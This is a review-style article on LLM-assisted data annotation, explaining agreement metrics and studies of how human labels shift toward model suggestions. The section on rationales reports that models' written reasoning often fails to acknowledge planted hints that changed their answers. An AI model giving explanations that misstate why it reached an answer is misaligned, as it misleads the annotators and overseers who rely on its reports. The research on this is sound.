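# LLM-Assisted Annotation: When Human Labels Converge on the Model's

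## Human annotation and the ways a model can assist it

Annotation, or labelling, means sorting texts, images or other material into categories from a fixed list. People used to do it unaided. Now a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, often labels the same material, and the annotator sees its answer, sometimes with written reasons. The annotator still chooses the final label, but people's labels tend to be closer to the model's answer when they have seen it than when they work alone. This may be because the model's answer helped them read the material better, or because they deferred to it.

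Developers use labels to train and test models. Social scientists count them. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists projects that trace "acts of God" through 88 novels and sort 3.3 million paragraphs of Chinese government policy. US agencies sort public comments on proposed rules, and *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) points out that the sorting shapes which arguments policymakers notice. People also rate the outputs of AI systems. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) stresses that training methods that learn from human feedback depend on those ratings being accurate.

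### Items, codebooks and gold labels

Suppose a city plans to close a branch library and asks residents for comments. One resident writes, "Sure, close the library. The kids can always do their homework at the bus stop." This comment is one item, and a research team wants two labels for it, the writer's stance and main argument.

The team first needs a codebook, a written list of labels with definitions and rules for applying them. Its entry for "safety" might read "argues that closure would expose people to physical danger", followed by a few examples. He et al. give every label an explanation, examples, non-examples, and borderline cases that they call near-hits and near-misses. Codebooks can be long. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) used two, with 20 and 41 labels, for quotes from community conversations in New York and Boston.

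A gold label is the label treated as correct when scoring a model or an annotator. It sometimes comes from a known fact, such as who wrote a text, and sometimes from experts. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026), two expert coders separately labelled 120 emails from the Apache Software Foundation, then settled their disagreements by discussion. Projects that hire crowdworkers usually take a majority vote, and Schroeder and colleagues required three votes out of five. If three annotators label the library comment "education" and two label it "safety", the gold label is "education" and doesn't show the other two votes.

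A good argument for voting is that individual mistakes tend to cancel. The raters whom Jain and colleagues hired to check facts in AI-written sentences were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority. But voting also needs a rule for ties, so some gold labels reflect that rule more than any annotator's judgement. Jain and colleagues counted ties as "inaccurate". *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports that ties in AfriHate, a collection of posts in African languages, were broken in favour of "hate".

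### Right answers and defensible answers

The writer of the library comment opposes the closure, so an annotator who records the stance as "supports" has missed the irony and is wrong. But when labelling the comment's main argument, one annotator picks "education" because the writer mentions homework, and another picks "safety" because the writer pictures children sitting at the roadside. Both can point to words in the comment and to a definition in the codebook. A labelling task is interpretive when, as here, competent annotators can defend different labels for the same item.

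Najera and colleagues found the same split in real data, where four LLMs' accuracy at labeling stance did little to predict how they would label themes. They gave the models 1,260 comments on a rule about what food shops must stock if they accept federal food benefits. Every model matched human stance labels about 93% to 96% of the time. But when the models named each comment's main argument in a word or two, one produced 137 distinct themes on average and another produced 237.

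*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) introduces the term "human label variation" for plausible variation in annotation, which may come from an ambiguous item, an uncertain annotator, a real difference of opinion, or several answers being correct. The term excludes errors, such as lapses of attention. Plank avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the views cannot all hold. She thinks a single gold label makes sense for "Is 'learn' a verb?" but much less for "Is this comment toxic?"

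Variation of this kind is information about the item. The three-to-two split on the library comment suggests that the comment makes two arguments in two sentences. A model trained on only the label "education" learns to treat the other reading as a mistake. But two tired annotators can also produce a three-to-two split, and Plank lists separating error from variation among the open problems. Belay and colleagues sort the causes of disagreement into faults in the task (unclear guidelines, missing context, careless work), ambiguity in the text, and differences in the annotators' backgrounds. A better codebook fixes some of the task faults. It would be odd to call differences in background a defect, so Plank wants researchers to publish every annotator's label alongside any majority label.

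### Kappa, alpha and F1

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. It flatters them when one label is common. Suppose annotators A and B each decide, for 100 library comments, whether "safety" applies:

| | B: safety | B: not safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A: safety** | 20 | 10 |
| **A: not safety** | 10 | 60 |

They agree on 80 comments. But each of them answers "not safety" 70% of the time, so they would agree often even if they labelled without reading. Cohen's kappa, in the form that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives, subtracts that chance agreement:

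$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.80, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected from two independent annotators with the same label frequencies, $0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.58$. Kappa is $0.22 / 0.42$, or about 0.52. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement instead, as $\alpha = 1 - D_o / D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. For the table above it is about 0.53, almost the same as kappa. Alpha also works where kappa does not fit, because it handles any number of annotators, missing labels and ordered scales. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) applies it to mixed groups of people and an LLM, to see whether the model agrees with the people as much as they agree with each other.

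*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls a kappa above 0.6 acceptable and one above 0.8 strong. Belay and colleagues report agreement of 0.27 for GoEmotions, a set of comments labelled for emotion, and 0.46 for HateXplain, which covers hate speech. Both fall below the usual cut-offs, although annotators who read emotion differently may all be doing the task properly. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio prefer versions of alpha that weight some disagreements more heavily than others, but concede that the weights make the result harder to interpret. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) treats agreement as an indicator that depends on context, not an absolute measure of quality, which is surely right for interpretive tasks.

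F1 usually compares a model's labels with gold labels. Say the gold labels mark 30 of the 100 comments as "safety", and the model marks 40, of which 24 match. Its precision, the share of its "safety" labels that are correct, is 24/40 = 0.60. Its recall, the share of the true "safety" comments that it found, is 24/30 = 0.80. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.80}{0.60 + 0.80} \approx 0.69$$

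A model that never used the label "safety" would be right on 70 comments out of 100, but its F1 for that label would be 0. When a codebook has many labels, researchers average the F1 scores. The plain average, macro-F1, gives a rare label the same weight as a common one. Researchers can also use F1 to compare two annotators. *Ebisu* (2026), a set of tests for LLMs in Japanese finance, reports F1 for its human labels alongside kappa and alpha.

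### Four workflows

A suggestion is a label that a model proposes and a human annotator sees. Suppose a model has labelled the library comment "safety". The workflow determines what happens next.

**Checking a pre-filled label.** The model labels every item in advance. The annotator opens the library comment, finds "safety" already marked, and either replaces the label or approves it by leaving it unchanged. Schroeder and colleagues built a version that marked the suggested labels with a coloured highlight. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) lists a similar method for obtaining gold labels, in which a strong LLM drafts the labels and people verify them.

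**Labelling with a suggestion beside the item.** The annotator sees the comment, then a line such as "Suggested tags: safety", then the full set of labels with none selected. She has to select a suggested label herself, but she may well have read the suggestion before forming her own view. Schroeder and colleagues ran two versions of this workflow, one with the plain line and one with a line saying that the tags came from AI.

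**Labelling first and seeing the model afterwards.** The annotator reads the comment and picks "education", and the software stores her choice. This is an independent label, meaning one given without having seen any model output. The software then shows her the model's answer, and she keeps or revises her label. In Najera and colleagues' version, one annotator and four LLMs each labelled 40 comments and copied out a short quote as evidence for each label. The LLMs then revised their labels after receiving one another's. Finally, the annotator saw every distinct label the models had produced in either round, each with a supporting quote, and could keep her own label, switch to one on the list, or write a new one. The second pass takes extra time, but it gives researchers the annotator's label for every item both before and after she saw the models' labels, which the first two workflows do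 not.

**Using model output to revise the codebook.** A model's answers can help a team revise its annotation rules without annotators seeing suggested labels for the items they are working on. He et al. had six LLMs apply an early codebook to 6,595 utterances from tutoring sessions and selected those on which the models disagreed most. Experts then did one of three things. They edited an LLM's proposed changes to the codebook, answered questions about unclear boundaries, or labelled the contested utterances and explained their choices. In the last two cases, an LLM turned the experts' input into new codebook text. If six models split evenly between "education" and "safety" on the library comment, the team might notice that its codebook has no rule for comments with two arguments, and write one. The models still have some influence, since their disagreements determine which rules get attention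 and an LLM may draft the wording.

Two known tendencies make the order of events matter. Anchoring is the pull of a first-seen value on a later judgement, whether or not that value is informative. Schroeder and colleagues expect it most where the first option is plausible. Automation bias, as Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) define it in *From Plausible to Actionable*, is the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. A colleague's pencilled note on the library comment could anchor an annotator, but it could not cause automation bias because it is not an automated recommendation.

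### What a rationale adds

Many systems show a rationale with the label. A rationale is the text a model gives as its reasons, whether or not those reasons produced the label. For the label "safety", it might read, "The writer implies that children will wait unsupervised at the roadside." An annotator who had thought only of homework can then reread particular words and check them against a definition.

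A model's rationale can also reveal a gap in the instructions. Fang and colleagues scored how specific students' study goals were, from 0 to 2, and compared an LLM with experts on ten dialogues. The model scored seven of them one point too high, and alpha was 0.222. In one of the seven, its rationale was that the goal was "specific, measurable, and actionable". Being measurable or actionable is different from being specific, so the researchers concluded that their prompt had not defined specificity tightly enough. After several rounds of revision, alpha reached 0.894.

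All of this can happen even if the rationale is not a true report of how the model reached its label. Herrewijnen and colleagues distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation looks to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process behind the output. They think LLM explanations are often plausible but doubt that they are faithful, partly because a model generates its explanation the same way it generates its answer, without access to information about how it produced that answer. Schroeder and colleagues note that the order in which a prompt lists the options can affect an LLM's labels. If the model had chosen "safety" because it was listed first, it could still have written exactly the same sentence about the roadside.

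Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, measured how often models acknowledge such influences. He planted hints in 498 multiple-choice questions and gave the questions to 12 reasoning models (models that write out intermediate steps before answering). When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the intermediate text but only 28.6% of the final answers, and the rationale an annotator sees is normally final-answer text. Exam questions with planted hints are quite different from library comments, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also documents unfaithful reasoning under ordinary prompts.

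Rationales still seem useful to annotators even when they don't show what caused the model's label. The annotator can check that the comment mentions the bus stop, whatever caused the model to write "safety". Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which seems too strict for annotation. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) takes the milder position that a fluent rationale may assist annotation without identifying the source of a decision. The risk is that the annotator skips the check and treats a well-written rationale as a sign that the label came from a careful reading.

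### Why people use assistance

Cost is the obvious motive for having a model assist annotators. Three experts described by He and colleagues each labelled about 500 policy paragraphs a week for three months just to refine a codebook. Speed is a weaker motive than it looks. Crowdworkers in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment spent 54 seconds per item unaided, 66 with pre-filled labels and 78 with suggestions beside the text, although an extra question about the quality of the suggestions may explain some of the difference.

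Model assistance is also attractive because annotators who work by hand apply the same rule inconsistently. Showing them all the same suggestion will raise their measured agreement, whether or not the suggestion is good. Some tasks are also hard for people to do unaided. The AI fact-checker that Jain and colleagues built was right on 87.7% of sentences, well above their raters' accuracy. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, expect the gap to widen and therefore plan to use AI to help oversee AI.

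A model can also remind annotators of labels they forgot, since nobody keeps 41 labels in mind for every quote. In the New York conversations, a majority of unaided annotators applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 of 200 quotes, while a majority of those who had seen GPT-4's suggestions applied it to 19. The unaided annotators may have missed the label on 15 quotes, or they may have had good reason to decide that it didn't fit.

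If the library comment is labelled "safety", the finished dataset does not show whether an annotator noticed the bus stop or just accepted the model's suggestion, so a reader cannot tell whose judgement the label reflects.

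## How far labels move toward the model's suggestions

Researchers measure how much a model's suggestions change labels by having people label the same items with and without suggestions, then comparing the results. In most of these experiments, the labels made with suggestions are closer to the model's. How much closer varies a lot, partly because researchers measure it in different ways.

### Uptake, label shift and convergence

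Uptake, the share of a model's suggestions that annotators adopt, doesn't measure how much the suggestions changed the labels. Suppose a model suggests one label for each of 100 library comments, and annotators adopt 80 of them, so uptake is 80%. If the annotators would have chosen the suggested label for 78 of the comments anyway, the suggestions changed almost nothing, but if they would have chosen it for only 40, the suggestions changed a great deal.

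A label shift is the difference between the labels people give the same items with and without suggestions. It can go in any direction, since an annotator who distrusts the model might avoid "safety" just because the model proposed it. Convergence is a label shift toward the model's labels. If unaided annotators agree with the model at rate $u$ and assisted annotators at rate $a$, convergence is $a - u$. In the example, convergence is either 2 or 40 points, with the same uptake.

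The room for convergence also matters. When unaided annotators already agree with the model 75% of the time, a rise of 20 points uses up most of the 25 that were available. Dividing by the room gives the share of the possible gap that closed:

$$g = \frac{a - u}{1 - u}$$

For the library comments, $g$ is $0.02/0.22$, or 9%, in one case and $0.40/0.60$, or 67%, in the other.

Convergence on the model is different from convergence among annotators. If two annotators both label a comment "education", see the suggestion "safety", and both switch, they have moved to the model's label, but their agreement with each other is unchanged. Two annotators who talk through the codebook may come to agree with each other without getting closer to the model's labels.

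Some checks for anchoring measure only agreement among annotators. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), which describes a hate speech dataset, reports a kappa of 0.59 when annotators saw a model's hints and 0.57 on 500 new samples without them. It concludes that the hints had a negligible effect. In *Digital Registrar*, two pathologists re-annotated 196 cancer cases without the LLM's draft, and their kappa differed by an average of 0.015. Neither comparison can rule out that the annotators moved toward the model together. This worries me more for hate speech than for pathology reports, where most fields have a right answer.

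<br>

In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), eighteen people divided videos into segments, and their segments were clearly more alike when they edited a model's draft. The paper's explanation is that the draft made the boundaries clearer without changing what the labels meant. But when people all edit the same draft, their segments would also be more alike if they simply left its boundaries in place.

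### Crowdworkers and community conversations

Schroeder and colleagues directly measured how far labels moved toward the model's suggestions. They took 200 quotes from the New York conversations, which dealt with COVID-19 resources and vaccine decisions, and had five crowdworkers label each quote. One group worked unaided. Three other groups saw GPT-4's suggestions, one as a plain list, one as a list that disclosed its AI origin, and one as highlighted labels. Each worker was in only one condition. The researchers also tried the plain list with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, and ran an unaided group and a GPT-4 plain-list group on 200 quotes from Boston.

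The number of annotators is 410 in the preprint and 350 in the abstract in the conference proceedings. Seven groups each labelled 200 quotes five times, for a total of 7,000 annotations, which would take 350 people at 20 quotes each. Some workers completed fewer than 20, which may explain the higher count.

The main measure is overlap. For each quote, let $A$ be the set of labels that GPT-4 suggested and $H$ the set that at least three of the five workers gave. The paper's appendix defines overlap as

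$$R = \frac{|A \cap H|}{|A|}$$

and averages it over all quotes with at least one suggestion. This is the share of GPT-4's labels that the crowd also gave. One sentence in the results section describes it the other way round, as the share of the crowd's labels that GPT-4 also gave, but the formula and the rest of the paper agree on the first reading. Overlap ignores any labels that workers added beyond the suggestions.

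| Votes needed for a crowd label | Overlap without suggestions | Overlap with GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

At the usual threshold of three votes, the suggestions closed about 68% to 78% of the possible gap ($(0.81 - 0.40)/0.60$ to $(0.87 - 0.40)/0.60$). Schroeder and colleagues do not calculate this share, but it follows from their figures. If the suggestions never led a crowd to drop a label it would otherwise have chosen, then the assisted crowds accepted roughly seven in ten of the GPT-4 labels that an unaided crowd would have left out.

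Majority voting can make the shift in individual workers' labels look larger than it is. If each of five workers has a 45% chance of choosing a suggested label, a majority chooses it about 41% of the time, but if each has a 70% chance, a majority chooses it about 84% of the time. So the jump from 40% to over 80% does not mean that individual workers doubled their agreement with GPT-4.

On average, workers who saw the suggestions adopted between 65% and 78% of them, while unaided workers chose the same labels between 30% and 54% of the time. These are ranges because the table gives only the shares of suggested labels with at least three, four and five votes. The average number of workers choosing a suggested label is the sum of those three shares and the shares with at least one and at least two votes, which must each lie between the three-vote share and 100%. Dividing that average by five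 gives the rate per worker.

Schroeder and colleagues also scored GPT-4 against the crowd's labels. Its average F1 was .47 against the unaided crowd and .79 against the crowd that had seen its suggestions in a plain list. Llama's F1 rose from .44 to .79 in the same comparison, although the crowd's overlap with its suggestions was only 65%. The two models' F1 against each other was .62, higher than either model's score against the unaided crowd.

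GPT-4's F1 rose unevenly across labels. It went from .20 to .76 for "Health Education & Support" but stayed at .81 for "Discussion of post-pandemic future". Labels with low starting scores had more room to rise, but "Unmet community needs" rose only from .45 to .55.

Shifts like these can change a study's findings. In the unaided labels, "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest of three personal motives for vaccine decisions, with 4 quotes. With suggestions, it rose to 19 quotes and became as common as "Getting back to normal". A health department reading the assisted labels would think that evidence mattered much more to these New Yorkers than one reading the unaided labels would.

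As in New York, assistance saved no time in Boston, where workers took 84 seconds per quote with suggestions and 72 without. Assisted workers reported more confidence in their answers, though. About 12% of answers to the comprehension checks were wrong, with no significant difference between conditions, which Schroeder and colleagues take as basic assurance that people still understood the task. But they had chosen those questions because nearly all annotators agreed on them, so the results are weak evidence about harder quotes.

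### Four policy experts

In a much smaller study a year earlier, *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts analysed interviews about AI policy in India with and without help from GPT-4.

The experts first listed topics. Two worked from the interviews alone, found 14 and 21 topics, and merged them into a list of 27. The other two also saw 22 topics from GPT-4. They found 14 and 12 topics, and merged them into a list of 12. Most of their edits grouped or removed the model's topics. All four experts then agreed on a final list of 20, including five that GPT-4 had missed, such as "Policing & Surveillance". This comparison is only suggestive, because two pairs of people could easily produce lists of different lengths without any model.

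The next stage gives firmer evidence. Each expert assigned the 20 topics to the paragraphs of two new interviews, working unaided on one and with GPT-4's labels already attached on the other. The researchers told them to check GPT-4's labels and correct them where necessary. One unaided expert and one assisted expert labeled each interview.

GPT-4's precision rose from 44.0% against the unaided experts' labels to 71.4% against the assisted experts' labels, and its recall rose from 57.7% to 79.5%. Average kappa between expert and model rose from .44 to .72. It rose on all four interviews, by .48 on one but only .09 on another. Choi and colleagues report a very small p-value for the difference, but their test treats about 176 paragraphs as separate data points even though only four people labelled them.

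Precision here is the same ratio as Schroeder and colleagues' overlap, but calculated for one person instead of a majority. The experts' 71.4% falls within the 65% to 78% range for individual crowdworkers, and their unaided 44.0% falls within the 30% to 54% range. The tasks differ and there were only four experts, but there is no sign in these figures that expertise protected them from the model's influence.

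### Why the two studies disagree on speed

Choi and colleagues report that their experts averaged 96.4 words per minute unaided and 225.0 with suggestions, an increase of 133.5%. These averages exclude one expert who was interrupted. The speeds listed for each interview imply that this expert was faster without suggestions, at 250.5 words per minute compared with 207.7 with them. Including all four experts reduces the increase to about 64%.

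The same expert also showed the largest rise in agreement with GPT-4, and Choi and colleagues kept that expert's labels in the analysis. Without them, average kappa would rise by about .18 instead of .28. The labels would still converge on GPT-4's, but the estimate of time saved depends heavily on this one expert.

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the remaining difference. Choi and colleagues' experts labeled hour-long interviews using topics they had defined themselves, with the model's labels already in place. The crowdworkers were new to their codebook, and their quotes averaged only 592 characters, so a suggestion could save hardly any reading. Those with a plain list had to read the suggestions, find the matching boxes and tick them, and all the assisted workers also had to rate the suggestions.

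Results from other long documents fit this explanation. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, 17 clinical research staff searched patients' notes for side effects of treatment. With AI assistance, their median time per note fell from 428 seconds to 242, and their accuracy improved. A pointer to the right passage helps a lot when someone is searching a long note.

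### Smaller shifts

Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, found much less movement. Two annotators checked an LLM's labels on 40 Polish texts, deciding which of 24 emotions and other qualities each text might evoke. They agreed with the model, and with each other, 70% to 80% of the time. When they labelled without seeing the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so the researchers went back to showing them.

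This is only mildly reassuring, because the paper gives no figure for the slight fall and the annotators did the blind round second, after checking the model's labels on 40 texts. The researchers had given them no definitions of the labels, so they may have learned from the model what counts as "inspiring" or "calm" and applied that in the blind round.

In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026), trained staff of the Global Terrorism Database recorded nine facts, including the country, the target and the number of people killed, for 212 sets of news documents about violent events. They sometimes saw answers extracted by GPT-4o-mini. When they did, they adopted 60% of the answers according to the abstract, or two-thirds according to the body of the paper, and took 25% less time.

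The experts accepted the model's suggestions at rates ranging from 92% for the country to about 40% for the location, so they were clearly willing to reject them. Gu and colleagues explain that the country has a rigid definition, while a location can be anything from a region to a single building. When one document named a district in Myanmar and a village within it, the model chose the district and the experts preferred the village.

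The annotators agreed with the model about 55% of the time without seeing its answers. That would put convergence at 5 to 12 percentage points, far less than an uptake of 60% might suggest. The estimate is rough because it compares clicking on a suggestion with typing text that matches it. The paper's appendix instead describes the 55% as agreement between assisted and unaided experts.

Evidence from search engines is harder to interpret. At TREC, a yearly evaluation of search systems, assessors grade how relevant passages are to a query. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a trial in which some assessors saw the grade an LLM had given each passage, with passages grouped by grade. According to an excerpt quoted in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024), LLM assistance did not appear to bring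 the results closer to those of fully manual grading. This could be because assessors mostly deferred to the LLM, or because they had little to correct, since the LLM's grades alone already ranked the search systems much as people did.

### Syntactic annotation before LLMs

Researchers had found convergence well before LLMs. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) studied people correcting the output of parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. For each word, an annotator records which other word it depends on and what the relation is. A parser's score is the share of words for which it gets both right.

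Five trained students worked on 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, one student wrote an annotation from scratch and another reviewed it. Two more students each reviewed the output of a different parser. The reviewers did not know whether they were correcting a person's work or a program's. This comparison is better than most because every version went through one human review and only the starting point differed.

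The Turbo parser scored 82.29% against the versions that began with a person and 89.16% against those that began with its own output. Berzak and colleagues report this improvement as a 38.79% error reduction, calculated with the same formula as $g$. Turbo's score was also higher, at 84.42%, against versions that began with the RBG parser's output, evidently because reviewers had accepted some choices that the two parsers shared.

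The fifth student then judged the places where the versions differed, without knowing their sources. The judges preferred the version that began with a person 57% to 64% of the time, depending on the kind of annotation. This rose to between 74% and 85% when a reviewer had approved something that only one of the parsers proposed, but was only 52% to 58% when both had proposed it. So convergence made the annotations worse here, mostly where the parsers disagreed.

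*Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (2023) reported a more favorable result for a Czech collection, where a high-accuracy parser made annotators faster and more consistent without reducing quality. The parser's accuracy may explain the difference, since reviewers who accept nearly all suggestions let few errors through when most suggestions are correct.

The table below puts the results on one scale. Berzak and colleagues calculated their own entry in the last column, and the other entries are derived from the published figures.

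| Study | Measure of agreement with the model | Unaided | Assisted | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schroeder and colleagues | Overlap, majority of five, GPT-4 | 40% | 81–87% | 68–78% |
| Schroeder and colleagues | Average F1, GPT-4 | .47 | .79 | 60% |
| Choi and colleagues | Precision, single experts | 44.0% | 71.4% | 49% |
| Berzak and colleagues | Turbo parser's score | 82.29% | 89.16% | 39% |
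| Gu and colleagues | Uptake against unaided agreement | about 55% | 60–67% | 11–26% |

The measures differ too much for a strict ranking, but the shares are largest for interpretive tasks and smallest for recording facts about events. This pattern is consistent with people being less willing to give up their own answer when they can check it.

### What a difference between groups proves

If two groups differ only in whether they see suggestions, a difference between their labels that is too large for chance must come from the assistance. Schroeder and colleagues recruited all their workers from one platform under the same criteria, and chance differences in who joined which group are very unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40 points, always in the model's direction. The cause is the assistance as a whole, which also included a line inviting workers to use the suggestions and a question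 asking them to rate the suggestions' quality.

In a small study, one unusual annotator can produce a difference, so Choi and colleagues had all four of their experts work both with and without GPT-4's labels. All four agreed with GPT-4 more when they had its labels, although for one of them kappa rose by less than .03. *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019) describes another safeguard, in which five experts returned from an earlier unaided project but only three ever received suggestions. If all five had changed their labelling over time, practice would be a more likely cause than the suggestions.

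A difference between groups does not show whether the new labels are better, because the unaided labels include people's oversights. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels texts by their speakers' characteristics, annotators missed that "Questo non sembra vegetariano!" ("This doesn't look vegetarian!") suggests a vegetarian speaker, but an LLM caught it. Moving toward the model would have improved that label, whereas Berzak and colleagues' judges usually thought the movement had made the labels worse.

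Berzak and colleagues could check whether labels that moved toward the model's suggestions were correct, because they had blind judges and detailed grammatical guidelines. Schroeder and colleagues had no panel of judges, and most of their quotes had no right answer, so the 15 additional quotes about data remain unexplained. No worker labelled the same quote both with and without suggestions, so the group averages also don't show who changed their mind. *WhoSaidIt* shows model output only after annotators have made a first judgement, and cites the anchoring found in both main studies as the reason.

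### Which conclusions depend on old models

The suggestions in the two main studies came from the November 2023 and January 2024 versions of GPT-4 and from Llama 3.1 70B, all long superseded. The unaided agreement rates of 40% and 44% and the five topics that GPT-4 missed are results for those models.

Newer models agree with people much more. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the labelling from 14 political science papers with 13 LLMs, three trained coders and 165 crowdworkers. Recent LLMs agreed with the coders about as often as the coders agreed with one another. The crowdworkers did substantially worse, which suggests that some of the low overlap in Schroeder and colleagues' unaided group may have been due to the crowdworkers rather than GPT-4.

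When people's unaided labels already agree more with the model's, there is less room for convergence, so a repeat of Schroeder and colleagues' experiment today might well find a smaller rise in agreement. The share of the gap that closes could be larger, because people may defer more to a model that is usually right, or smaller, because the remaining disagreements may be ones on which they hold firm views.

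Berzak and colleagues found in 2016 that parsers' suggestions pull human labels toward their own, so the effect does not depend on GPT-4. Better models may, however, change which labels are affected. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found that disagreements between LLMs and people cluster on the texts that also divide people. Suggestions from a current model would therefore leave most labels unchanged and mainly affect contested items like the library comment.

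## Which annotators, tasks and interfaces make the shift larger

Model suggestions closed from about a tenth to more than three quarters of the gap between people's labels and the model's. The studies behind those figures differed in their annotators, tasks and interfaces all at once, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. Finding out requires an experiment that varies one condition at a time. The predictions in the largest such experiment on annotation come from survey research, where people were checking each other's answers long before LLMs.

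### Dependent verification

Suppose a survey coder assigns an occupation code to a respondent's job description, and a second coder checks the result. In dependent verification, the second coder sees the first code and looks for a mistake, while in independent verification, they code the description again without seeing the first code.

*Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012) reports that coders doing dependent verification missed at least half of the errors they were checking for, and that workers checking lists of housing units added only 81% of the missing units. Independent verification catches more errors, but it costs more, is harder to organise and has errors of its own.

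Checking a pre-filled label is dependent verification with a model as the first coder. The workflow in *WhoSaidIt* is closer to independent verification, because annotators label in batches of more than 10,000 items before they see any model output. An expert then reviews a subset chosen for its disagreements, so the review is likely to miss a mistake that the annotator and the model both made.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) applies four principles from Lyberg and colleagues' work to AI suggestions. One is that people try to save effort. Accepting "safety" for the library comment takes a click, while rejecting it means searching the codebook for something better. Beck and colleagues therefore predicted that annotators would make fewer corrections when each one took more work.

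People also rely on shortcuts instead of weighing every case. An annotator who sees several good suggestions at the start may decide the model is reliable and stop looking closely. The prediction was that if the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, this would change how people treated the later ones.

Liking or trusting a source can override reasoning about what it produced, so Beck and colleagues expected people's attitudes toward AI to affect their accuracy and how often they made corrections.

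Finally, people expect a system's output to follow some logic, so an annotator may look for a reason behind an odd suggestion that is simply a mistake. Beck and colleagues made no prediction about this because their experiment could neither create nor observe this expectation. They added one prediction of their own, that a bonus for accuracy would discourage shortcuts.

### The emissions experiment

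Beck and colleagues recruited 2,784 US crowdworkers to check figures from companies' greenhouse gas reports. Each screen showed a table and a line such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI. Is this correct?" Scope 3 covers a company's indirect emissions, such as those from business travel, but not those from the electricity it buys. Experts had already established the right answers.

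The researchers wrote the values themselves instead of using an AI, and modelled the wrong ones on mistakes that LLMs had made with similar tables. They could therefore control which tables contained errors and what kind.

They varied three things, each with two versions, and randomly assigned people to one of the eight combinations:

- Some annotators who marked a value as incorrect had to type the correct one, while others only had to mark it.
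- The first three values were either all right or all wrong.
- Half the annotators heard that the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task.

Everyone saw the same ten tables. The first three were part of the treatment, so only the last seven counted toward the results. Of those seven, three had correct values and four had wrong ones.

An annotator can make two kinds of mistake here. Overcorrection is marking a correct value as wrong, and undercorrection is accepting a wrong value. If $C$ is the number of correct values and $C_O$ the number of those that the annotator rejects, and if $I$ is the number of incorrect values and $I_U$ the number of those that she accepts, then

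$$\text{overcorrection} = \frac{C_O}{C}, \qquad \text{undercorrection} = \frac{I_U}{I}$$

Say an annotator rejects one of the three correct values and accepts two of the four wrong ones. Her overcorrection is 1/3, or 33%, and her undercorrection is 2/4, or 50%. She handled two correct values and two wrong ones properly, so her accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. For everyone in this experiment,

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{3 \times \text{overcorrection} + 4 \times \text{undercorrection}}{7}$$

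An annotator who accepted everything would score 43%, and one who rejected everything would score 57%. Annotators averaged 66% to 68%, so they did read the tables, but the task was hard for them.

The experiment by Beck and colleagues shows which conditions make people accept more suggestions. It can't measure label shift or over-reliance because no group worked without suggestions, which they list as a limitation. Without such a group, nobody knows which of the accepted errors people would have avoided on their own.

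### Having to type the correct value

People who had to type a replacement made fewer corrections, as predicted. They accepted more wrong values and rejected fewer right ones.

Beck and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the requirement "reduced human engagement" and increased acceptance of incorrect suggestions. But accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.028), and it should have dropped if people had simply stopped checking. By the formula above, if undercorrection rose by one point, overcorrection must have fallen by about six to produce that gain, so the extra work mostly discouraged people from rejecting correct values.

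A plausible explanation is that an annotator who has to supply a number must first look for it in the table. If she suspects 533 is wrong but can't find a better figure, she may look again and realise that 533 was right. An annotator who only has to click "incorrect" can act on a vague suspicion. Beck and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the results better than a loss of engagement does.

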